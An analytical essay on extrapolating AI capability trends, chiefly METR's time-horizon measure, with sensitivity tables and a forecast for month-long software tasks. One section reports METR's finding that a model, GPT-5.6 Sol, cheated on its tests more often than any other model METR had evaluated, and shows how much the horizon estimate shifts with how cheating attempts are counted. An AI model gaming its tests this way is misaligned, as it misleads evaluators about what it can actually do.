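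An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds, on average, on about half of its attempts at tasks that take people two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The success rate can differ greatly from task to task. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so someone who knows the code would often be quicker.

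### When the long tasks run out

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the 50% horizon for the end of the year. The longest so far was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the old trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra's central forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But METR soon estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. On the old trend, that gain would have taken almost nine months.

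The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans about two years of progress at the seven-month pace. The interval is wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, according to Cotra's post. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before* reports. When an AI succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the data no longer determine where its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve. In May 2026 METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its measurements above that level were unreliable.

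In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated. The three estimates below, reported by R&D World, differ only in how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (95% range 13 to 11,400) |
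| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest. On the seven-month trend, that gap represents more than two and a half years of progress. METR didn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

Other errors matter less to a forecaster than their size suggests, because they shift the time horizons without much changing how fast they double. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human task times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

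On a logarithmic scale, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A 2.3-fold shift changes the date of any milestone by about eight months at the old pace, which is tolerable in a forecast ten years ahead but large in a forecast of next year. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule one out, because METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a small uneven error in the fitting procedure. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

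### Is every doubling the same size?

A straight line in the logarithm of the time horizon treats every doubling as an equal step. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises by the same amount with each doubling of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs by letting the data determine the shape of the relationship. It was close to straight over most of the range, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

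Nguyen and Fithian checked this by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Their two models predicted better than a version of METR's model on all 12 scores. Most of the improvement came from six AIs from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the methods give nearly the same curves, so the flat region affects the earlier part of the trend more than its latest values.

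For a forecaster, this is the same problem as miles per gallon and gallons per mile. If ability rises steadily and difficulty is a curved function of log time, the logarithm of the time horizon can't also rise steadily. Its growth rate is

growth of ability ÷ extra difficulty per doubling of task length.

Suppose steady progress doubles the horizon every seven months where its relationship to difficulty is straight, and each doubling adds only a quarter as much difficulty in the flat region. Going from 2 minutes to 30 takes about four doublings, which would take 27 months at the normal pace but only seven in the flat region. A trend fitted only to those seven months would forecast far too much progress.

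METR's points seem to lie so close to a straight line because they measure each AI's ability, expressed in hours and minutes. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's horizons with their own estimates of ability, which don't depend on converting difficulty into human time. After they stretched and shifted their estimates to match METR's scale, the two agreed almost perfectly, with an *r*² of 0.996.

This makes the trend in ability more trustworthy and its conversion into hours less so. The longest tasks take about 30 hours, and no one knows how difficulty grows with length beyond that. If each further doubling of length adds twice as much difficulty as before, time horizons will grow half as fast while ability improves at the same pace. If the relationship between length and difficulty flattens again, time horizons will jump.

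The time a task takes humans isn't always a good guide to its difficulty, either. METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues, in which human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad set of economically relevant work.

### The sigmoid dispute

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. They found that the curve's *inflection point*, where growth in minutes per year starts to slow, had already passed, on June 6, 2025. The sigmoid had an average squared error of 27 on horizons measured in minutes, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

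Much of the difference arises because the two teams measured error on different scales. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a given percentage counted equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimized squared error in untransformed minutes. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes and GPT-5's is 137 minutes. The table shows how each method penalizes a curve that is 10% too high for GPT-5 or double the correct value for GPT-4.

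| Miss | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 10% too high | 188 | 0.009 |
| GPT-4, twice too high | 16 | 0.48 |

When the curve is fitted in minutes, the small miss on GPT-5 counts about 12 times as much as the large miss on GPT-4, whereas in logarithms it counts about one fiftieth as much. The fit in minutes therefore follows the newest models very closely and is barely affected by the first five years of the record. Those models span little more than a year, and over so short a period an exponential, a straight line and the middle of a sigmoid look much alike.

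The comparison also favored the sigmoid because it has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two, and because METR's curve was not meant to minimize error in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They say that continued exponential growth remains plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is.

The fitted curve nevertheless implied a ceiling of at most about four and a half hours, which later models could test. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the curve fits the newest models closely, so the ceiling can't be much more than twice that. METR had already published a figure of about five hours for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but the dataset that Ge and colleagues used stopped one model earlier. Eleven days after the date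 on their paper, METR added Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval that started at 5.3 hours, above the curve's ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, which is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for basic language models and one for the reasoning abilities that developers began adding in 2024. Each sigmoid grows by a roughly constant percentage before its inflection and levels off afterwards. Their product grows fastest while both are growing, more slowly once one has leveled off, and not at all once both have. Growth can continue at the old pace only if new technologies arrive as fast as old ones level off, as new types of engine did for the airspeed record until 1976.

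Ge and colleagues estimated inflection points of November 2024 for the basic models and June 2026 for reasoning. Their forecast stayed close to METR's until July 2026 and then flattened, so the data could begin to distinguish the two only as METR's suite became unreliable. Evidence since then points against flattening. In November METR updated its plot with much longer tasks, including some that were more open-ended, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can answer their central question, whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come.

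METR considered a logistic curve but rejected it because its data showed no sign of slowing. It added that early data can't show where the curve's ceiling is, which is also a problem in forecasting solar power. For the same reason, early data can't show that the ceiling is far away.

Astral Codex Ten ranks the paper first among premature forecasts of a slowdown, ahead of the solar scenarios and of United Nations birth rate projections that kept predicting an end to steady declines. For a forecaster with no model of what drives AI progress, the blog again suggests Lindy's law. If the current trend began in 2019, the law gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years, which is high enough to take into account but too low to be the central forecast.

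### Evidence that the pace has doubled

Other researchers have argued that progress is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. The report also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

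The published evidence relies on a capability index, and the result depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a chart of public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with the Mythos generation and otherwise progress at the old rate. Adding unreleased internal models makes that reading untenable and raises the estimated speed-up on the index to about 1.9 times.

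A jump could still explain part of the rise. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data well. Only the steeper slope would continue, so a forecast that extends a single line drawn through both would wrongly repeat the one-time gain every year.

A forecaster can extend the level of the index at its earlier pace or its recent one, or treat the pace itself as the trend variable. The recent pace is 29 points a year by dprkay's reading, and dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15.

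| What continues | Points gained in one year | Points gained in two years |
|---|---|---|
| The old pace, 15 a year | 15 | 31 |
| The new pace, 29 a year | 29 | 58 |
| Yearly doubling of the pace | 42 | 126 |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that a naive extrapolation with compounding acceleration implies *superintelligence*, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The evidence for the compounding is a single change of pace. If the pace multiplies by 1.3 a year instead of 2, the two-year gain in the last row falls to 76 points, and if it multiplies by 3, the gain rises to 211. There is reason to expect some compounding, since better AI systems can speed up the research that produces their successors, but the data don't yet show how strong that effect is.

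Faster progress may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. A program can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to *reinforcement learning*, a training method that rewards a model for success. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks.

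### From test tasks to real work

Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Graders gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82%. The two models score about the same on Epoch AI's index, so someone who extended the index would have forecast about the same performance for both.

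METR has long warned of such a gap. Its tasks are cleaner than most real work because they have clear instructions and a program can check them. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

Companies have begun to publish data on their own work. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

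METR's formula can translate this into a time horizon. The odds of success rose from 0.30 to 0.85, so their natural logarithm rose by 1.05. With a *β* of 0.7, the horizon doubled 1.5 times in seven months, or once every 4.7 months. The October horizon would be about 2.4 hours, close to what METR measured for GPT-5 on its test tasks. By this rough measure, success on OpenAI's real work trailed success on the test tasks by a little over a year, but was growing at least as fast as the long-run trend.

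The result looks much worse at the higher standard of 80% success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the companies' internal 80% time horizons with METR time horizons estimated from scores on Epoch AI's index. For matching models, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on September 1, the index implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

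These findings are consistent only if success on real work falls slowly as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon of about two hours is at least 10 times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes, which implies a *β* of about 0.4. With this value, the rise from 23% to 46% corresponds to 2.6 doublings in seven months instead of 1.5. The time horizon of OpenAI's agents therefore appears to be growing quickly at 50% reliability and slowly at 80%, though the two comparisons cover different months.

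Some of the gap may come from tasks that no one could complete. If 15% of the tasks people hand to an AI are impossible as stated, the AI has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With a *β* of 0.7, this cuts the 80% horizon to a quarter of its length, but the 50% horizon by only about 30%. Impossible tasks could then account for a fourfold gap, far short of the 33-fold gap that Naam found. Naam lists this objection, along with the possibilities that Epoch AI's index is the wrong basis for comparison and that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies that published data.

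As agents improve, a company's researchers are likely to give them harder work, which holds down the success rate in the company's data even while the agents get better. METR's fixed suite avoids this problem, but it eventually runs out of difficult tasks. The company's success rate is the better variable for forecasting how much work AI will take over, provided that the company also reports how the tasks have changed.

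### Abilities that have no trend yet

All of these methods need a record of partial success. Erdil argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks AI can already do at a basic level, but a poor way to predict when AI will first do tasks it can't yet do at all.

In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. Erdil notes that it included none of the abilities that seemed most important by 2025, such as answering questions, writing programs and doing mathematics. In 2013 Frey and Osborne assumed that a programmer would have to specify what a computer should do in every situation. Language models now do many tasks that no one knows how to specify that way.

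The same mistake can occur in a careful economic forecast. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation roughly as follows. AI can do about 20% of tasks, and 23% of those are worth automating, so it affects 4.6% of all tasks. Cutting the cost of each affected task by 15% raises output by about 0.8%. The 20% figure measures current AI ability, but the forecast holds it fixed for a decade. If AI could do 40% of tasks and half of those were worth automating, the same method would give 3.5%.

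Erdil's alternative resembles Cotra's biological anchors. Evolution found the human brain's learning algorithm using at most about 10⁴⁵ operations, and Erdil estimates that people have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in their own search. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere between the human total and evolution's on a logarithmic scale, a thousandfold increase in the human total by 2030 gives a 16% to 20% chance of finding an algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil halves the upper figure to allow for errors in the model and treats the resulting 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 as a floor. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of an even spread, which has little evidence behind it. The calculation is more useful as a check on forecasts that treat a score of zero as proof that an ability is far away.

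For its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the results useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Choosing what to test is part of AI research, so any forecast of how quickly AI will speed up its own development depends heavily on when models can choose tests well. But a count of zero useful designs, like the ARC-AGI-3 scores of March 2026, can't distinguish models that are almost good enough from models that are nowhere near. Grading each design would let forecasters track progress before the first success.

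## Choosing the variable: a procedure and a worked AI forecast

Demographers, engineers and AI researchers have all extrapolated variables that seemed sensible but gave poor forecasts. There is no formula for choosing the right variable, but the mistakes tend to repeat, and a forecaster can catch many of them by following these steps in order.

1. Name the outcome that the decision depends on. A pension agency needs the number of people alive at each age, and a software company needs to know how much of its own work an AI can take over. Such outcomes often have short or messy records, so in practice the forecaster extends a stand-in. The stand-in is failing if it reaches the forecast level and the decision stays the same, or if it hides differences that matter, as Epoch AI's index did for two models that did unequally well on real work.

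2. List the variables linked to that outcome, including its inputs, its price and rival measures of the same thing. Each gives "the trend continues" a different meaning, and someone who looks at only one can't see that there was a choice. The drawback is that a long list gives a forecaster who wants a particular answer more places to find it. Variables that are powers of one another add nothing when the trend is log-linear.

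3. Restate the forecast in each variable and look for a break that has no precedent. This is how a flat line in yearly solar installations turns out to mean that growth drops by almost a third at once. Restating takes a conversion rule, such as the one from death rates to life expectancy, and the rule may fail outside the conditions it assumes. If every variable shows a break, the forecaster has either slipped in the conversion or found a real constraint, as when two companies' share of the world's compute passes 100%.

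4. Split totals into their parts. Record life expectancy rose in a straight line while one of its main sources, the fall in child deaths, was running out. Parts are noisier than totals, though, and extending each one separately can build in a slowdown, as it did in Social Security's projections by cause of death. Running the same split over past decades is a good check. If it would have predicted slowdowns that never came, the method is producing them.

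5. Backtest at the horizon the decision needs. A straight line in women's life expectancy had a modest error in forecasts of up to 25 years and by far the worst in forecasts of up to 50. Long tests use up the record, since sixty years of data allow only one thirty-year test with thirty years left to fit. A ranking that flips between women and men in the same country, or when the starting year moves a little, deserves no trust.

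6. Write down the variable, the transformation and the years to fit before the result comes in. Otherwise the forecaster can always find, later, a line that fitted all along. The price is being stuck with the choice when a better measure appears. People who announce a new measure just after missing on the old one have skipped this step.

7. Vary the weakest parameter. Cotra varied the required compute widely but not the growth rates, which were what went wrong. Varying a parameter takes little work, but the forecaster has to admit which number is a guess. If the answer hardly moves, it may be robust, or the forecaster may have varied the wrong number.

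8. Report the spread across variables as well as the error range within one. The range around a single trend assumes that the trend is the right one. Even the bottom of the 90% range that Tuljapurkar and colleagues gave for Japan's life expectancy in 2050 now looks hard to reach. A wide spread annoys anyone who has to set a budget. If it is so wide that it would never change a decision, the forecaster should go back to the first step and ask for a more answerable question.

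### Drawing the line afterwards

A 2021 argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, shows why it helps to write down the choice of variable. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy gradually, because every very powerful system would follow a slightly weaker one that was already useful. Yudkowsky thought a system could go from minor importance to overwhelming power very fast. When Christiano kept asking for predictions to bet on, Yudkowsky replied that smooth trends are obvious only in hindsight, when somebody can always draw a straight line "once they know which graph to draw". A forecaster doesn't know which of the available graphs will stay straight.

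Yudkowsky and Christiano tried this out on the board game Go, in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Yudkowsky saw a leap, but Christiano pointed to a graph on which Go programs had improved by about one stone, the unit of handicap in Go, each year since 1980. By that measure, AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero was perhaps six years ahead of the trend. Yudkowsky asked whether somebody had searched in hindsight for a unit that made the jump seem small, when the obvious unit was Elo, a rating based on the chance of winning.

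Christiano reasonably replied that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. But the unit did matter. Christiano redid the calculation in Elo and found AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. Progress had been running at about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for extra hardware and other distortions, Christiano settled on about ten years. Changing the unit had increased the estimated jump by more than half.

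Christiano's more general reply was a rule for predicting which trends will continue. Metrics that many people are working hard to improve tend to move smoothly because somebody has already made the easy gains, while metrics that few people care about can jump when a serious team starts working on them. Go was one of the neglected metrics, since very little money had gone into Go programs before DeepMind's. The rule fits some of the AI record, such as the jump in scores on ARC-AGI-3 when it was brand new. It also depends on effort growing steadily. If companies stop raising their spending, even a metric that many people are working on can depart from its trend.

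Yudkowsky objected that big advances often come from small areas that few people were working on. Spending on the Wright brothers' airplane was a tiny part of all spending on travel, and work on the first nuclear reactor was a tiny part of all military research. Christiano's rule doesn't say whether to count the small area or the whole field, and the choice can change the trend. The missile that launched Sputnik in 1957 had a far longer range than the V-2, the German missile of about fifteen years earlier, so a graph of missile range has a jump. But its range was only about double that of a Second World War bomber, so a graph that includes everything that could deliver a bomb is much smoother.

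The rule helps a forecaster choose between variables, but it leaves enough freedom that the forecaster still has to record the choice in advance. Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a question they disagreed on, whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano first put the probability at 4%, then raised it to 8%, and remarked that it was hard to get such a forecast from a trend line so early. Yudkowsky put it at at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold.

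If an event happens that one person gave 16% and another gave 8%, it shifts the odds toward the first person's view by a factor of two, which is useful but small evidence. Christiano had worked out that if one forecaster says 4% and another says 12%, eight such events must all fail to happen to shift the odds by the same factor toward the forecaster who said 4%. Track records build up slowly, which is a reason to start them early and to include dull questions.

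### What the height of the line means

A trend can stay straight, on a variable the forecaster chose in advance, and still not answer the question. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that extending a steady line by a year or two often works. But people want to know what will happen in the world when the line reaches a given level. The page uses the example of *perplexity*, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next word of a text. Perplexity has fallen along a fairly straight line for years, but nobody knew in advance which level of it would correspond to which level of chess skill. GPT-3 was good enough to sell and GPT-2 wasn't, but a graph of perplexity didn't show where between them that threshold lay.

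Demographers don't have this problem, because a life expectancy of 90 means the same thing in any year. AI forecasters can reduce it by choosing a measure whose units are already meaningful, such as METR's time horizon, since a month-long task is a more informative milestone than a perplexity of 5.

The time horizon is still only a milestone on the way to something else. Two forecasters on AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, used METR's trend to date the arrival of an AI that could replace the best human programmers. One thought this required an 80% time horizon of a month and a half, and the other thought it required ten years. The gap is a little over six doublings, which take almost two years at the fastest recent pace and more than three and a half years at the long-run pace. The forecasters used the same data and the same trend but disagreed about how long the time horizon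 had to be, and I don't see how more trend data could have settled that.

### How long a trend lasts

Forecasters also have to decide how far to extend the line. Astral Codex Ten says the best way is to understand the process, as epidemiologists do when they work out how many people are left to infect. It recommends Lindy's law for forecasters who don't understand the process.

Suppose a forecaster comes across a trend at a random moment in its life. Then the fraction of its life that is already over is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the trend has run for *T* years and will end within the next *s*, that fraction is at least *T*/(*T* + *s*). The chance of this is

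1 − *T*/(*T* + *s*) = *s*/(*T* + *s*).

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with a sign beside a geyser. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, the formula gives an 86% chance of another within the hour. If it was 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million. When *s* equals *T*, the chance is one half, so a trend's median remaining life equals its current age. The mean remaining life is infinite, because the formula leaves a small chance of extremely long survival, so "on average" must mean the median.

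The argument assumes that the forecaster knows nothing else and examines the trend at a random moment. Somebody who knows that solar power can't supply more energy than the world uses shouldn't apply the law past that point. The second assumption is doubtful, because people tend to examine a trend when it has just become famous or seems to be faltering.

The answer also depends on which start date we choose for the trend, and the law doesn't determine that choice. The 22% chance that the AI trend breaks within two years came from dating it from 2019. Dating it from 2017, the year Astral Codex Ten gives for the first GPT model, gives 18%. But METR's time horizons have grown faster since about the start of 2024, and if we count that faster growth as the trend, it is less than three years old and the chance is about 41%.

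United Nations projections of birth rates show what happens without such a rule. In many countries the birth rate has fallen steadily, but successive editions have projected that the fall would soon slow down. Astral Codex Ten's chart shows one projection after another diverging from the actual birth rate. Birth rates can't fall forever, and the fall may recently have ended in South Korea, though it continues in Colombia and Chile. The mistake was to assume in each edition that the fall was about to end.

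Suppose a birth rate has fallen steadily for 20 years. Lindy's law gives a 20% chance that the fall ends within five years. If it continues, the chance drops to 17% for the next five years, and then to 14% for the five after that. A forecaster whose central forecast is always an immediate slowdown is choosing the less likely outcome, and should become a little less willing to choose it after each miss. One of these forecasts will eventually be right, but that will be little evidence of skill.

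Astral Codex Ten argues that people who say AI will never reach some alarming level should either offer a model of what drives progress or accept Lindy's law. That seems fair for the next few years. The argument is weaker against someone who doubts that the trend will last another decade, because Lindy's law makes a break within ten years more likely than not.

### When will AI finish month-long software tasks?

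A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. If the 50% time horizon is now *H* hours and doubles every *d* months, it reaches 167 hours after

*t* = *d* × log₂(167/*H*) months.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives both inputs, drawing on press reports about the METR update that Kinniment and colleagues published on November 20, 2026. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a 40-hour work week is the 50% horizon, reaching a 167-hour work month takes log₂(167/40) = 2.06 doublings, or 7.4 months. Counting from the date of the update, AI would complete month-long software tasks half the time by July 2027.

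The first step is to choose the outcome, including the success rate, which need not be 50%. If *β* is 0.7, as in the earlier example of METR's formula, an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has a 10% horizon of about 350 hours, so it can already complete some month-long tasks at least one time in ten. That might be enough for someone who can easily check the answers and try again, although retrying helps less than it might seem to, since GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. The AI's 80% horizon is about 10 hours and is projected to reach 167 hours in February 2028.

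The forecast also depends on the type of task. The July 2027 date applies to software tasks that a program can check. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction.

#### Which doubling time?

Estimates of the doubling time have kept getting shorter. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its tasks in early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days.

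The figures from August 2025 allow a small backtest over a period close to the one that matters here. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. Extending that for a year gives 17 hours at the historical pace, 20 hours at the 2024 pace and 33 hours at the 2025 pace. The reported horizon is about 40 hours, so the 2025 pace came closest but was still too slow. Forty hours was the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. In an informal poll, about ten METR staff gave an average chance of 29% that the horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026.

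This is one test over one year, on a task suite that changed halfway through. Forecasts based on recent data have also done poorly elsewhere, as when demographers extended the mortality stagnation of the 1960s. Arguments for faster progress have failed too. Greenblatt had seen fairly good reasons to expect a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two hours. In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr says that most people come to trust straight trend lines only after seeing their own guesses do worse.

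There are two reasons to suspect that the fast pace won't last. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can no longer grow much faster than the total. joelbkr suspects that some of the speed-up since 2024 was never general, because the tasks METR can measure increasingly resemble the tasks companies train on. If so, general ability might double every six months, with extra progress wherever companies direct their training. A six-month doubling moves the date to December 2027.

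#### Varying the assumptions

The table changes one input at a time, then two together. The last column gives the forecast date for year-long tasks (2,000 hours), which are 5.6 doublings away.

| Assumption | Wait for month-long tasks | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace continues | 7.4 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| True horizon is 2.3 times higher (92 hours) | 3.1 | February 2027 | March 2028 |
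| True horizon is 2.3 times lower (17 hours) | 11.7 | November 2027 | December 2028 |
| Pace of 2025 (135 days) | 9.1 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Long-run pace (210 days) | 14.2 | January 2028 | February 2030 |
| Growth of compute halves | 14.8 | February 2028 | April 2030 |
| Each remaining doubling is twice as hard | 14.8 | February 2028 | April 2030 |
| Compute growth halves and doublings are twice as hard | 29.7 | May 2029 | August 2033 |

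If human task times are systematically off by a factor of 2.3, the error ErnestScribbler considered, every forecast date moves about four months earlier or later. Using the long-run pace instead of the recent one delays the forecast by seven months for month-long tasks and a year and a half for year-long ones.

Halving the growth of compute doubles *d* if the horizon grows in proportion to compute, as in the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. But the recent pace doesn't fit that model well. With the model's multiplier of 0.89, compute would have to grow 13-fold a year for the horizon to double every 3.6 months, and OpenAI's compute has been growing about 3.9-fold. A forecast of July 2027 therefore continues the past trend if the variable is time, but breaks with it if the variable is compute. Something besides compute must be adding to the pace, perhaps training on checkable tasks or AI's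 own help with research.

If compute accounts for only the old seven-month trend, and the rest of the progress continues, halving compute growth lengthens the doubling time to 4.8 months instead of 7.2. The forecast date becomes September 2027 instead of February 2028. joelbkr, one of the model's three authors, now leans toward thinking that remarkable milestones will arrive before any compute slowdown has much effect.

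The assumption about difficulty has less evidence behind it. The unevenness that Nguyen and Fithian found was mostly below 30 minutes, and their data stopped at about 30 hours. METR's newer, longer tasks rely on estimates of how long people would take, and those estimates could contain an undetected error that grows with task length. If only the final doubling, from 83 hours to 167, is twice as hard, the forecast date is October 2027.

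Doublings could also get easier. The forecasters on AI 2027 gave substantial weight to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from 3.6 months, this barely changes the date for month-long tasks, which comes after 7.0 months instead of 7.4. But the times add up to a finite total,

3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 3.6/0.1 = 36 months,

so the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. The starting horizon doesn't appear in that sum. An AI that could handle only tasks of a few nanoseconds would get there on the same day, which is a good reason not to use the curve far from the present.

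Extending *β* also gives an infinite horizon if *β* falls in a straight line, because it eventually reaches zero and METR's formula for the horizon divides by it. A contributor to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a discussion on LessWrong, thinks this shows why the horizon could plausibly become infinite, but prefers to extend the horizon itself because the trend in *β* is so noisy. Across companies, that trend became statistically significant only with Claude Opus 4.5.

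#### The spread across variables

The variables linked to the horizon give their own dates for month-long tasks at 50%.

| Variable extended | Trend | Date |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Doubles every 3.6 months | July 2027 |
| OpenAI's compute | Grows 3.9-fold a year | January 2028 |
| The world's AI compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year | July 2028 |
| Success on OpenAI's own research tasks | Continues as from March to October 2026 | March 2028 to March 2029 |

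For the compute rows, a horizon 4.2 times as long requires about five times as much compute, using the same multiplier of 0.89. The last row starts from a horizon of a little over two hours, more than six doublings short of a month. Its range comes from *β*, where a value of 0.4 implies a doubling every 2.7 months and 0.7 implies one every 4.7 months. Both rest on two data points, so this row is the least reliable, but it is also the closest to what an employer would want to know.

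Across the four variables, the dates run from July 2027 to March 2029, a range of about 20 months. The 2.3-fold error in the horizon, in either direction, covers nine months. The forecast depends most on the pace of the next two doublings, and then on whether the question concerns test tasks or a company's own work. Lindy's law, applied to the fast pace since 2024, gives roughly an 18% chance of a break in that pace before July 2027 and a 37% chance of one before July 2028, when the same line reaches year-long tasks. I therefore give July 2027 as the central date for METR-style tasks, treat early 2028 as quite possible, and put much less weight on any single date for year-long tasks.

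New data will start to separate these forecasts fairly soon. The horizon should reach 80 hours in early March 2027 at the recent pace, or about 57 hours at half that pace. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 times the lower end, so it will take several new models to tell the two apart unless the longer tasks have made such intervals much narrower.
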